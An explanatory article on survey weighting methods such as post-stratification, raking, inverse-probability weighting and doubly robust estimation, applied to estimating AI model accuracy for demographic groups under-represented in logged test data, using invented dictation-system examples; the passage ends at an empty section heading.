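# Survey weighting for estimating AI accuracy in demographic groups that test data under-cover

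## Who is missing when a model is tested on logged user data?

Survey weighting is a family of statistical methods for learning about a population from a sample that does not resemble it. If a poll has reached too few young people, the pollster counts each young respondent as more than one person and each older respondent as less than one, so that the weighted sample has the same age mix as the country. Pollsters and government statisticians have used these methods for decades. The methods now matter for AI too, because people often test AI models on samples that nobody designed.

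Evaluators often measure a model's accuracy on *logged data*, the records a system keeps of its real use. They compare some of the model's outputs with correct answers. These records include only people who used the system, so some demographic groups are scarce and others are absent. Purpose-built test collections can also under-cover groups. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that working-age adults who speak fairly standard varieties of a language dominate the usual test collections for speech recognition. If the model works less well for the missing people, the measured accuracy will be too high, and it may be impossible to tell from the records alone.

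### Accuracy for whom

*Group accuracy* is the model's rate of correct outputs averaged over the members of one demographic group in a *target population*, counting each member once. The target population is all the people the figure should describe. The definition is incomplete unless testers name this population, and they often don't.

In an invented example, people aged 65 and over make up 20% of the adult population but 5% of a phone dictation system's logs. In those logs, the system is right 80% of the time for them and 92% for younger people, or 91.4% overall. The direction of the difference is realistic. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that speech recognition is often less accurate for older adults than for college-age and middle-aged adults.

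The 80% accuracy figure describes older people who left records. Suppose that of every 100 people aged 65 and over, 20 use the system, 60 own a suitable phone but do not use the system, and 20 own no such phone. The system is right 80% of the time for the users, and would be right 72% of the time for the non-users with suitable phones and 64% of the time for the people without them. Accuracy for this age group is then 80% if the target population is current users, 74% if it is people who could use the system, and 72% if it is all adults.

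All three are legitimate quantities. A company that wants to improve the product for existing customers needs the figure for current users, while a public agency that plans to replace a paper form with dictation needs the figure for all adults. It is a mistake to measure accuracy among users and report it as accuracy for older people.

There is some reason to expect differences of this kind inside a single age group. One of the studies in that review measured word error rates, roughly the share of words the software gets wrong, on commands that older people read aloud to a voice assistant. The rate was 0.22 for people with normal cognition and 0.27 for people with mild cognitive impairment. If people with memory trouble are also less likely to take up dictation, the logs will contain too many of the easier speakers. (For people who have never used the system, accuracy is hypothetical. An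 auditor has to decide what they would dictate, and on what device, before the question has an answer.)

Four symbols make the distinction exact:

- *A* is the demographic group, here "65 and over" or "under 65".
- *X* stands for the other variables that the data record about a person, such as region or type of phone.
- *M* is 1 when the model's output is correct and 0 when it is not.
- *S* is 1 when a person ends up in the test data and 0 otherwise.

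Group accuracy is $P(M=1 \mid A=a)$ over the target population, but the logs give $P(M=1 \mid A=a, S=1)$. In the illustration above, with all adults as the target, these are 72% and 80%. The two are equal when, within the group, being in the data is independent of whether the model is right. The notation *A*, *X* and *S* follows Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), who compare a model's performance in selected data with its performance in the full target population in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They warn that when selection has distorted the data, a comparison of groups may be invalid unless the analyst states assumptions about how the selection works.

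### From a person to a test record

Survey researchers distinguish the target population from the *sampling frame*, the list from which they draw a sample, and call the mismatch between the two coverage error. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) applies these ideas to records from online platforms, where the platform takes the place of the list. A researcher may have every record from a platform and still have no data on people who never joined, so more data from the same source does not fill the gap.

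*Coverage* can mean the share of a group that could appear in the data or the share that does appear. The second can be much smaller, because a person appears only if they own a device, use the product and agree to logging, their record is kept after data cleaning, and someone knows the correct answer for it. The table shows how many of 10,000 adults remain at each stage for the invented dictation system, with one record per person for simplicity.

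| Stage | Under 65 | 65 and over | Older people's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Own a suitable phone | 7,600 | 1,600 | 17% |
| Use the system | 3,800 | 400 | 10% |
| Agree to logging | 1,900 | 160 | 8% |
| Survive cleaning | 1,520 | 80 | 5% |
| Have a known correct answer | 760 | 40 | 5% |

Although 80% of the older people could appear in the data, only 2% do. No single loss looks dramatic, but the losses multiply across stages, and a younger person ends up 4.75 times as likely as an older one to be in the test data. The last stage removes half of each group, which reduces the number of test cases but doesn't change the age mix.

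Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), based on a large survey of American adults, reports that 97% of those under 30 own a smartphone, compared with 79% of those 65 and over. The gap by income is about as large, with ownership at 80% in households earning less than $30,000 and 98% in those earning $100,000 or more. The age gap is wider for chatbot use. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 66% of adults under 30 ever use an AI chatbot, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Use by these two age groups also varies by product, at 61% and 19% for ChatGPT and 10% and 1% for Claude, so an age correction worked out for one company's logs may not fit another's.

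Consent is harder to observe, since people who refuse leave little data. Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off* describes a real counterpart of the invented system, in which the company stores and reviews a sample of audio recordings and transcripts from users who opt in. *Opting in but not Donating* offers some evidence on who agrees to share data. Researchers asked people in Germany, around the 2025 federal election, to donate their Google search data, and younger people were more likely both to opt in and to finish the donation. Donating a search history takes more effort than tapping a button during phone set-up, so the age effect may differ in size there.

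Demographic effects are easiest to overlook during data cleaning, because the rules are written about recordings or accounts rather than people. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) drops every recording with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels, a sensible threshold for comparing systems. But age tends to make voices quieter and breathier, according to *Back to Basics*. With the same background noise, older speakers will therefore probably fall below the threshold more often. *Back to Basics* also uses hand-picked clips of older speakers, chosen because the effects of age stood out from other influences such as dialect. This isolates age well but makes the sample less like older speakers in general. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023), a guide to documenting platform data, includes a question about whether the criteria for choosing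 records systematically exclude some groups of users, which would catch such cases.

Companies clean their data too. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains how the company prepares Signals, its public statistics on ChatGPT use. OpenAI excludes users who opted out of sharing messages for training, users who report an age under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts that were banned or deactivated. For a separate analysis of how use grows, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI also excluded people who sent no message in the 28 days after creating an account. Each exclusion has a good reason, but anyone who reused the same data to measure accuracy would be leaving out the same users and conversations.

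The remaining records still need correct answers to compare with the model's output. A person can transcribe dictation recordings, but the ones they can't make out are likely to be the ones the software also got wrong. Open-ended chat lacks even a precise standard of correctness. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had two people judge whether a chatbot had completed the user's task, and they agreed on 62% of the conversations.

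### Records are not people

The table gave each person one record, but real logs hold more records for some people than for others. For example, one of four older users of the dictation system might be practised and dictate 30 messages, of which the system transcribes 27 correctly. The other three dictate 10 messages each, and the system transcribes 7 correctly for each person. The pooled accuracy is 48 out of 60, or 80%, but the average accuracy across the four people is 75%. The pooled figure is higher because the practised user had 90% accuracy and supplied half the records.

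An analyst who has only the records cannot treat them as independent reports, each from a different person. Sometimes the analyst cannot correct for this because the records have no lasting link to an account. Sen and colleagues, who make both points, give Wikipedia page views as an example of such records.

Hicke and Tomlinson drew two samples from Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs from April to September 2024. For the first, they took about 1,000 conversations at random from each day, 175,061 in all. This is a sample of use, so a person who chatted daily had many more chances of being included than a person who tried the chatbot once. For the second, they grouped users by the number of days each had been active, drew about 250 users for every number from 1 to 49 and about 250 more from those active on 50 days or more, and kept every conversation those users had. This produced 11,905 users and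 812,650 conversations, about 68 per user.

The sample of users also doesn't represent the user base. Far more people use Copilot on a few days than on many, but users active on 1 to 10 days fill only ten of the fifty activity levels, or about a fifth of the sample. Hicke and Tomlinson deliberately over-sampled heavy users so that they could describe each level with some precision. Estimating an average over all users would require weighting each level by its actual share of the user base. Within each level, they averaged each user's conversations by day, then across days, and then averaged across users, so a person with 400 conversations counted no more than a person with four.

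Heavy users differed from light users in nearly everything the study measured. Compared with people active on 1 to 10 days, those active on 26 days or more had a completion rate 19 percentage points higher for summarising, 3.6 points higher for simple look-ups and 4.8 points lower for finding websites. People who became heavy users already behaved like heavy users in their first conversations, so a tester cannot use their early records as a substitute for light users.

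"Completion" here differs considerably from accuracy. A language model assigned the labels, and many of the conversations it marked incomplete had no real task in them (a user who typed only "Hi", for example), so the researchers treat the measure as a sign of how concrete the task was. The check on those labels also shows the effect of weighting. The model agreed with the two human judges on 52% and 39% of the conversations in the sample they read. That sample over-represented rare labels, and reweighting it to the real mix of labels raised the estimates to 72% and 81%.

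The study did not break its users down by age, but survey answers suggest that older users use chatbots less often. Pew Research Center found that 31% of adults under 30 use chatbots daily, compared with 7% of those 65 and over. Among people who ever use chatbots, nearly half of the younger group and about three in ten of the older group are daily users. Adults under 30 are therefore 2.9 times as likely as those 65 and over to ever use chatbots, but 4.4 times as likely to use them daily. As a result, counting records instead of users will usually make older people look scarcer.

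Even the choice between sampling conversations and sampling messages changes results. For an earlier paper, OpenAI's researchers sampled conversations and took one message from each. For Signals, they sample messages directly, and OpenAI notes that this shifted the reported shares somewhat.

Studies that reuse public datasets can have the same problem. WildChat contains conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their data, and researchers have used it to build benchmarks. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users resemble Copilot's heaviest users more than Copilot's ordinary users. OpenAI used a sample of WildChat conversations to check the automatic classifiers behind Signals. The check may well be sound, but it provides less evidence about how the classifiers handle occasional users.

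### Few, unrecorded or absent

People say that a group is "missing from the data" in three situations that call for different remedies.

Sometimes a group is present in the test data but has few members. In the invented dictation system's test data, 100 of the 2,000 records come from older people. They therefore have too little influence on the overall accuracy, which weights can correct. The estimate for older people themselves is also noisy, and reducing that noise mostly requires more test cases. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* encounters this noise when it combines several traits into finer subgroups, some of which have too few speakers to judge. Published statistics can also omit small groups to protect privacy. OpenAI (2026), for example, releases a Signals figure only when it covers a sufficiently large population.

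A group can also be well represented in the logs without the tester knowing which records belong to it. OpenAI does not collect its users' gender and knows the age only of those who report it. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) compares genders by whether a user's first name is typically masculine or feminine, and omits everyone whose name is neither. More records from the same logs would not show who belongs to the group, so the tester has to ask people, link the logs to another source, or rely on a proxy such as the name.

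Some people are missing from the logs entirely. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) distinguishes this case from scarcity. Testers can weight up a category with few records, though this makes the estimate less precise, but no weight can correct for a category with no records. If its members had no chance of entering the data, collecting more logs won't help either, and the tester needs data from elsewhere or assumptions about people nobody has observed. Whether an absence is a gap depends on the target population. The absence of under-18s from Signals matters for a claim about all users but not for a claim about adults.

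The situations are easy to confuse because which one applies depends on how finely people are divided into groups. Hadfield and Konya score samples from 0 to 1 by how closely their make-up matches the population's. Seven waves of an international survey about AI, each with roughly 1,000 people, averaged 0.99 on gender but 0.34 on country, gender and age combined. Even an ideal sample of that size would score only about 0.79 on the combination. Similarly, the dictation logs include few older people and no older people without a suitable phone. A weight that raises the older share from 5% to 20% makes older people with suitable phones represent those without them.

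## How do post-stratification, raking and inverse-probability weighting work?

With $M_i$ still 1 when the model is right for person $i$ and 0 when it is wrong, and $w_i$ as that person's weight, the weighted accuracy is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i w_i M_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where both sums run over the people in the test data. (If the logs hold several records for one person, the analyst can average those first.) Post-stratification, raking and inverse-probability weighting all end in this formula. They differ in how they set the weights, and so in what the analyst must know about the people who are missing.

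### Post-stratification

To post-stratify, an analyst sorts the test data into cells, such as age groups, and finds out how many members of the target population belong to each cell. If cell $c$ has $N_c$ people in the population and $n_c$ in the test data, everyone in it gets the weight $N_c/n_c$. The weighted accuracy is then

$$\hat\mu_{PS}=\sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\,\bar M_c,$$

where $N$ is the size of the population and $\bar M_c$ is the accuracy measured in the cell.

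At the rates in the earlier table, a town with 20,000 adults under 65 and 5,000 aged 65 and over would supply the dictation system's 2,000 test records, 1,900 from the younger group and 100 from the older. Each younger person in the data therefore stands for 10.5 townspeople, and each older person for 50. Analysts often rescale these weights to average 1, which doesn't change the result because only the ratio between them matters. The rescaled weights are 0.842 for younger people (80% of the population divided by 95% of the data) and 4 for older people (20% divided by 5%). Weighting lowers the overall accuracy estimate from 91.4% to 0.80 × 92% + 0.20 × 80% = 89.6%.

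Population counts are easy to find for one variable, but with two the analyst needs joint counts, such as the number of townspeople who are both over 65 and rural. The number of cells grows quickly with every variable added. *Multilevel Calibration Weighting for Survey Data* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman) gives an example from a 2016 American election poll of 2,062 people. Eight variables, including education, income, race, age and region, produced 12,347 possible combinations, and the cells that contained at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population. Even with five of the variables, nearly a quarter of the population fell in empty cells, where $n_c$ is zero and the weight is undefined. An analyst can merge cells until none is empty, but then has to treat the people in each merged cell as alike.

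### Raking

Raking needs only a separate set of totals for each variable, which is often all an analyst can get. Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, describe the case in which one file has counts by age and another has counts by occupation, but nobody has cross-tabulated the two.

Raking repeatedly applies post-stratification to one variable at a time. Suppose the 2,000 dictation records also show whether each person lives in an urban or rural area, and that, according to published figures, 20% of the town's residents are 65 or over and 30% live in rural areas. For 2,000 people, the targets are 400 older and 600 rural. The analyst first weights the older records by 4 and the younger ones by 0.842, which corrects the age totals but gives a weighted total of only 480 rural people. The analyst then multiplies the rural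 weights by 600/480 and the urban weights by 1,400/1,520. This corrects the area totals but slightly upsets the age totals, so a second round begins.

| | Test data | Round 1, age | Round 1, area | Round 2, age | Round 2, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, urban | 1,520 | 1,280 | 1,179 | 1,195 | 1,191 |
| Under 65, rural | 380 | 320 | 400 | 405 | 409 |
| 65 and over, urban | 60 | 240 | 221 | 210 | 209 |
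| 65 and over, rural | 40 | 160 | 200 | 190 | 191 |
| All 65 and over (target 400) | 100 | 400 | 421 | 400 | 401 |
| All rural (target 600) | 420 | 480 | 600 | 595 | 600 |

After two rounds, both totals are within one person of their targets. According to R Documentation's help page for *rake*, a raking function in the statistical language R, the procedure always converges if no cell is empty. With empty cells, it converges if some joint distribution has the same empty cells and the required totals. The totals can be joint counts, so an analyst who has age-by-sex counts from one source and area counts from another can rake on both.

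Raking matches the totals but keeps the test data's link between age and area. In that data, the odds of living in a rural area are 40 to 60 for older people and 380 to 1,520 for younger people, so they are 2.67 times as high for older people. Each step multiplies the weights of everyone in an age group or area by the same number, which leaves this ratio unchanged. For the same reason, at convergence an older person's weight is 4.44 times that of a younger person in the same area, whether urban or rural.

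That assumption about who is missing can be wrong. Suppose a census later shows that 240 of every 2,000 townspeople are both older and rural, rather than the 191 that raking estimated, with the age and area totals unchanged. The records then under-represent older people much more in rural areas than in urban ones, and each of the 40 older rural records should have had a weight of 6 instead of 4.8. How much this matters depends on the accuracy in each cell. Suppose the system is right 92.5% of the time for younger urban people, 90% for younger rural people, 90% for older urban people and 65% for older rural people, which is consistent with the 92% and 80% for the two age groups. Raking then gives an overall accuracy of 89.1%, and post-stratification on the census's joint counts gives 88.6%.

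The error would disappear if living in a rural area lowered accuracy by the same number of points in both age groups, because the average would then depend only on the age and area totals, which raking gets right. So raking can fail only when age and area interact both in who is missing from the test data and in how accurate the model is.

Deville and Särndal place raking in a wider family called *calibration*. A calibrated set of weights stays as close as possible to some starting weights $d_i$ while reproducing known population totals $t_x$ exactly:

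$$\sum_i w_i x_i = t_x.$$

Each definition of "close" gives a different method. Squared distance leads to a standard regression estimator, which sometimes assigns negative weights. Classical raking uses another definition, which always gives positive weights but occasionally makes them extremely large. Other definitions keep every weight between chosen limits. In large random samples the choice makes little difference to the estimate, and Deville and Särndal suggest that analysts may choose based on convenience.

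The choice of calibration method matters for logs because they are not random samples. *Models for Contingency Tables with Known Margins* (Little and Wu, 1991) compares raking with three other methods that agree with it in large random samples. When the sampled population differs from the target population, each method gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that makes the observed data most probable, under a different model of how the two populations differ. For raking, that model is the multiplicative one in the example. An analyst who picks a calibration method for logged data is therefore making an assumption about who is missing, usually without stating it.

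### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting starts from that theory and makes it explicit. Let $x_i$ hold everything recorded about person $i$, including the demographic group, and let

$$\pi_i=P(S_i=1\mid x_i)$$

be the person's participation probability. The weight is $1/\pi_i$, since someone with a one-in-fifty chance of being in the data stands for about fifty people like them.

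In the dictation example, 760 of 8,000 younger adults reached the test data, a probability of 0.095, and 40 of 2,000 older adults did, a probability of 0.02. The inverses are 10.5 and 50, the same as the post-stratification weights. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* (Wu, 2022) shows that this holds in general. Post-stratification is the special case of inverse-probability weighting in which everyone in a cell has the same probability of inclusion.

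The formula at the start of this section divides by the sum of the weights. Another version divides by the known population size, but it can produce an accuracy above 100% if the estimated weights are too high. Wu recommends dividing by the sum of the weights even when the population size is known.

The designer of a survey sets the participation probabilities, apart from people's refusals to answer, but nobody sets them for logs. The statistician Mary Thompson, whom Wu quotes, points out that treating a person's presence in such data as random at all "is itself an assumption". A participation probability here is part of a model, and it describes how often people with given characteristics would end up in the data if many similar people faced the same choices about phones, apps and consent.

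The analyst cannot estimate that model from the logs alone, because everyone in them took part. The analyst also needs a *reference sample*, a census or probability survey that records the same characteristics for the whole target population. It does not need to include data on the AI's accuracy.

A classifier trained on the pooled datasets to tell log users from survey respondents estimates the chance that a member of the pooled file came from the logs. That chance depends on the size of the survey, so it is not the participation probability that the weights require. Suppose a survey draws 1,000 townspeople at random and gets 800 younger and 200 older ones. In the pooled data, 1,900 of 2,700 younger people come from the logs (0.70), as do 100 of 300 older people (0.33). Weighting by the inverses, 1.42 and 3, raises older people's share from 5% to only 10% and gives an accuracy of 90.8% instead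 of the correct 89.6%.

Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, offer a better way to combine the two sources. They begin with an ideal case in which the analyst knows $x_i$ for all $N$ people in the population. The log-likelihood of a participation model with parameters $\theta$ is then

$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_{i\in L}\log\frac{\pi(x_i,\theta)}{1-\pi(x_i,\theta)}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\{1-\pi(x_i,\theta)\},$$

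where $L$ is the set of people in the logs. The logs are enough to compute the first sum. The second runs over the whole population, including people whom nobody has recorded, but it is just a population total, and estimating totals is what probability surveys are for. Each member of the reference sample $R$ has a design weight $d_i$, the number of people that member stands for. Putting the survey's estimate in place of the total gives the *pseudo-log-likelihood*:

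$$\ell^*(\theta)=\sum_{i\in L}\log\frac{\pi(x_i,\theta)}{1-\pi(x_i,\theta)}+\sum_{i\in R}d_i\log\{1-\pi(x_i,\theta)\}.$$

The analyst chooses the $\theta$ that makes this as large as possible. The usual form for the probability is logistic,

$$\pi(x,\theta)=\frac{e^{x^{\top}\theta}}{1+e^{x^{\top}\theta}},$$

and with it the best $\theta$ satisfies

$$\sum_{i\in L}x_i=\sum_{i\in R}d_i\,\pi(x_i,\theta)\,x_i.$$

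The left side is the number of people in the logs with each characteristic, and the right side is the number the model predicts. A computer starts from $\theta=0$ and adjusts it in steps (the Newton–Raphson method) until the two sides are equal.

In the town, each of the 1,000 survey respondents has a design weight of 25. The 200 older respondents represent 5,000 people, of whom 100 are in the logs, so the fitted probability is 0.02. For younger people it is 1,900 out of 20,000, or 0.095. The fitted $\theta$ has a constant of −2.25 and a coefficient of −1.64 for being older. With a single yes-or-no variable, this method produces the same weights as post-stratification but takes more work. It becomes useful when $x$ includes age in years, income, region and education together, because a model with a dozen coefficients can estimate a probability for every combination, including those whose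 post-stratification cells would be empty.

If the analyst has only population totals and no person-by-person survey file, Wu gives a variant that solves

$$\sum_{i\in L}\frac{x_i}{\pi(x_i,\theta)}=t_x.$$

This is the calibration equation again, with $1/\pi$ as the weight. If $\pi$ is an exponential function of $x^{\top}\theta$ instead of a logistic one, the solution is raking.

Statisticians still disagree about the best way to fit the participation model. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov (2025), in *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art*, report an objection from Beaumont and colleagues that the second term of the pseudo-log-likelihood uses only the survey, which makes estimates less precise by leaving out relevant information in the logs. Wu has a more basic worry that applying decision trees and random forests, which are designed for prediction, to the pooled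 data without a proof that the final estimate is sound can repeat the mistake of the shortcut.

Very small estimated probabilities produce extreme weights under any of these methods. A person with a probability of 0.0001, for example, gets a weight of 10,000. Wu suggests using the probabilities only for sorting. The analyst ranks the people in the logs by estimated probability and divides them into equal-sized groups, perhaps five, with at least 30 people in each. The analyst then uses the reference sample to estimate what share of the population falls in each group's probability range, and post-stratifies on the groups.

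### Predicting accuracy instead of participation

The analyst can also model the outcome instead of participation. The analyst fits a function $m(x)$ to the logs to predict the chance that the AI model is right for a person with characteristics $x$, applies it to every member of the reference sample, and averages the predictions using the survey's design weights. In the town, the predictions are 92% for the 800 younger respondents and 80% for the 200 older ones, so the average is again 89.6%. A version called nearest-neighbour matching uses no formula and gives each survey respondent the result of the most similar person in the logs.

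The agreement between the methods is a product of the simple example. With many variables, the analyst has to guess the shape of either the participation model or the outcome model, and a bad guess biases the answer. The *doubly robust* estimator uses both:

$$\hat\mu_{DR}=\frac{1}{\hat N_R}\sum_{i\in R}d_i\,m(x_i)+\frac{1}{\hat N_L}\sum_{i\in L}\frac{M_i-m(x_i)}{\pi(x_i)},$$

where $\hat N_R$ and $\hat N_L$ are the sums of the weights in the two samples. The first term is the average prediction. The second estimates, from the people in the logs, how far the predictions are off, and corrects for it.

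If the outcome model ignores age and predicts 91.4% for everyone, the first term is 91.4%. In the logs, this prediction is 0.6 points too low for younger people and 11.4 points too high for older people. With the right participation weights, the average error is 0.80 × 0.6 − 0.20 × 11.4 = −1.8 points, and adding it to the first term corrects the estimate to 89.6%. If instead the participation model is wrong and gives everyone the same probability, but the outcome model correctly predicts 92% for younger people and 80% for older people, the errors average zero within each age group. Weighting the groups differently then has no effect, and the estimate is still 89.6%. If both models ignore age, the estimate stays at 91.4%.

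Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulated population of 20,000 with four known characteristics. They drew a skewed sample of about 500 and a reference sample of about 1,000, and repeated this 10,000 times. The unweighted average was 28% too high. Inverse-probability weighting was about 25% too high when the participation model left out one important characteristic, and so was prediction when the outcome model left it out. The doubly robust estimate was never off by more than 0.2%. The pooling shortcut was 14% to 17% too high even with all four characteristics.

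Those trials never dropped the characteristic from both models at once, as happens in practice when nobody has recorded it. Double robustness gives an analyst two chances to choose the right formula for the available variables, but it does not correct for a variable missing from both datasets.

### Weights from published summaries

Someone auditing an AI system may have detailed logs but no access to a person-by-person survey file, only to the percentages and averages that a statistical office publishes. Raking works with such figures, and so does its generalisation, *entropy balancing*, which can also match averages such as mean age. It picks weights $p_i$, adding up to 1, that stay as close as possible to equality,

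$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_i n p_i\log(n p_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i p_i\,\Phi(x_i)=\hat\phi,$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the logs, $\Phi(x)$ lists the published characteristics and $\hat\phi$ holds their published values. The solution always has the form $p_i\propto\exp\{\lambda^{\top}\Phi(x_i)\}$.

*Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) starts from the weakness that that form contains only terms for published statistics. If the statistical office publishes the share of older people and the share of rural people but not the share who are both, entropy balancing, like raking, can't ensure that the weighted sample has the right share of older rural people.

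In their method, the analyst chooses the form of the weights separately from the published summaries that the weights must match. The model $w(x;\alpha)$ may include a term with no published summary, such as age combined with area. The analyst then chooses $\alpha$ so that the weighted logs reproduce the summaries that are published. Because those summaries are themselves estimates, the method also lets the matched values differ from them, with a penalty that is larger when the summaries come from a larger sample.

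With $K$ published summaries, however, the model can have at most $K+1$ unknown parameters. The town has two summaries, which allow three parameters, and raking already uses all three for a constant, an age effect and an area effect. To add an interaction, the analyst must drop one of these effects or find another published figure. If there are more summaries than the model needs, the analyst can use the extra ones to test the model statistically.

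In simulations with a strong interaction and 1,000 people in each dataset, the 95% confidence intervals from entropy balancing contained the true value in 66% of runs. Those from the new method did so in 95% of runs when it used the correct form of the weights. With a wrong form, the new method was about as biased as entropy balancing.

Sheng and colleagues also tried to predict deaths among 1,395 lower-income breast cancer patients in the United States, using the records of 3,140 higher-income patients and summaries of six characteristics of the lower-income group. Entropy balancing closed part of the gap between the two groups' death rates. A model with an interaction between tumour size and age came close to the actual rates over two years. The test had accepted this interaction and rejected two others. The result is encouraging, but the researchers could see the true death rates and knew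 that entropy balancing had fallen short before they looked for an interaction. An auditor who has never observed the missing people would not know that the weighting had fallen short.

### The conditions the methods share

All these methods use the people in the data to stand in for people outside it, and they are valid only if that substitution is fair. *Ignorable selection* is the condition that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, being in the data is unrelated to whether the model is correct:

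$$P(S=1\mid x,M)=P(S=1\mid x).$$

It fails, for instance, if people give up on dictation because it misunderstands them. Analysts cannot detect this from the data, which contain no results for the people who left.

Wu suggests an indirect check, which is to find a variable that resembles the outcome and appears in both the logs and the reference sample, then compare how it depends on the other characteristics in each. For dictation, the variable might be how often speakers say other people ask them to repeat things. If older rural people in the logs report this much less often than older rural people in the survey, the recorded characteristics do not capture everything that matters.

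The choice of variables can matter more than the choice of method. Chen and colleagues analysed 9,301 people from commercial volunteer panels, using two large government surveys as reference samples. Inverse-probability weighting, prediction and the doubly robust estimator produced nearly identical estimates when given the same basic demographics. One of the surveys also recorded whether people did volunteer work. Adding that and the survey's other extra variables sharply lowered the estimates of how many Americans take part in school groups and service organisations, probably because people who join survey panels are also more inclined to volunteer.

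*Positivity* requires every member of the target population to have some chance of being in the data, so that $P(S=1\mid x)>0$ for all of them. Townspeople without a suitable phone violate this condition because they have no chance of being in the logs. Ben-Michael and colleagues state a weaker form that applies to each cell as a whole, and the 65-and-over cell meets it because some of its members are in the logs. The weaker form relies more on the assumption of ignorable selection, since older phone owners then represent older people without suitable phones.

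Finer cells make it more plausible that the people within each cell are alike, but they also make empty cells more likely. Adding variables therefore doesn't automatically make a weighted estimate safer, and it usually reduces precision.

The last condition is that the reference source must describe the right population and measure the same variables in the same way as the logs. Logged data can easily violate this condition. If a 70-year-old dictates on a phone registered to her daughter, the logs may count her as 45, while the census counts her as 70. The weights will then multiply the wrong records, and checking the weighted totals won't reveal the error because they still match the census exactly. The reference survey can also miss people. When several surveys are available, Wu advises choosing one first for variables related to participation or the outcome, and then for sample size.

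## When does weighting change the accuracy measured for a single group?

Weighting the dictation logs to the town's age mix lowered the overall accuracy from 91.4% to 89.6%, but accuracy for people aged 65 and over was 80% both before and after. The same thing happens whenever all $n_a$ members of group $a$ in the test data share one weight, $w_a$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat\mu_a&=\frac{\sum_{i\in a}w_a M_i}{\sum_{i\in a}w_a}=\frac{w_a\sum_{i\in a}M_i}{w_a\,n_a}\\
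&=\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i\in a}M_i .
\end{aligned}
$$

If everyone in a group has the same weight, that weight cancels when the group's accuracy is calculated, whether it is 4 or 400. Matching the population's demographic shares therefore corrects the overall accuracy but does not change the accuracy for each group or the gaps between groups. This holds for post-stratification on age group alone and for inverse-probability weights from a participation model that contains only age group. An audit can truthfully describe its results as "weighted to the census" and still report unadjusted accuracy for every group.

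### Differences inside the group

To move a group's figure, the weights have to differ among its members, and the differences have to go along with the model's mistakes. With $\bar M_a$ as the group's unweighted accuracy and $\bar w_a$ as its average weight,

$$\hat\mu_a-\bar M_a=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_a(w,M)}{\bar w_a},$$

where the covariance runs over the group's members in the test data.

Suppose frequent technology users make up 90% of the older people in the logs but only 50% of the older people in the town. The system is right 82% of the time for these frequent users and 62% of the time for other older people.

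| People aged 65 and over | Share of logs | Share of population | Relative weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent technology users | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 82% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 50% | 5 | 62% |

The unweighted accuracy is 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 62% = 80%. Weighting by the population's shares gives 0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 62% = 72%, the figure the first section gave for all older adults. The two match because, in this example, infrequent users in the logs are on average as hard to transcribe as infrequent users in the whole town. The weighted estimate also depends heavily on a few people, since 10 of the 100 older people in the test data now account for half of it.

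When the weighting variable has two values, weighting changes the group's measured accuracy by the difference in shares times the difference in accuracy, here −40 percentage points × 20 points = −8 points. If accuracy for frequent users and other older people differed by only 5 points, the group's measured accuracy would fall by 2 points. If the difference stayed at 20 points but frequent users were 55% of the logs instead of 90%, it would fall by 1 point.

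Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, call a variable like technology use a *prediction error modifier*. A variable $Z$ is a prediction error modifier if the model's average error in the data differs between people with different values of $Z$. This depends on the model and the measure of error, so living in a rural area might be a modifier for one speech recogniser but not for another trained on more rural speech.

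An auditor can look for modifiers in the logs, which record both the characteristics and the model's results. The auditor needs a reference sample to find out whether a modifier is distributed differently in the population. If a variable's distribution differs between the logs and the population but the variable is unrelated to errors, weighting on it makes the estimate noisier without making it more accurate.

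A characteristic can be a modifier even when the model has no flaw. In an example that Steingrimsson and colleagues simulate, the outcome becomes less predictable as a characteristic $x$ increases, so even the best possible prediction has larger errors at high values of $x$. If people with high values of $x$ are more common in the target population than in the data, the measured error is too low.

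### Targets for the group itself

Weights built for the whole population often vary inside a group, but they may still misrepresent the group's makeup. In the raking example, the system was right 90% of the time for older urban people and 65% of the time for older rural people. Raking on the town's age and area totals gave older rural people a weight of 4.8 and older urban people 3.5, which lowered the measured accuracy for older people from 80% to 78%. Weighting by the census's joint counts of age and area lowers it to 75%. The two methods' estimates differ by 3 points for older people but only half a point for the whole population.

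Political surveys have the same problem. The Cooperative Election Study, a very large American survey, has weights that match the adult population on age, sex, race, education and past voting, among other things. In *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, Soler noticed that men were 53% of the blood donors in the survey but 46% according to blood centres. Starting from the survey's weights, Soler then raked five groups separately, each to its own published demographics. Among federal employees, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose from 48% to 57%. Among blood donors, crime victims, college students and military personnel, it shifted by about one to three points.

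Soler had no record of how these groups voted, so the new figures may not be closer to the truth. But the same procedure changed the figure for one group by nine points and for another by one, so an auditor probably can't assume the general weights are good enough. For the dictation system, the useful total is the share of frequent technology users among people aged 65 and over, and the share among all adults is a poor substitute.

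### From a screening trial to everyone eligible

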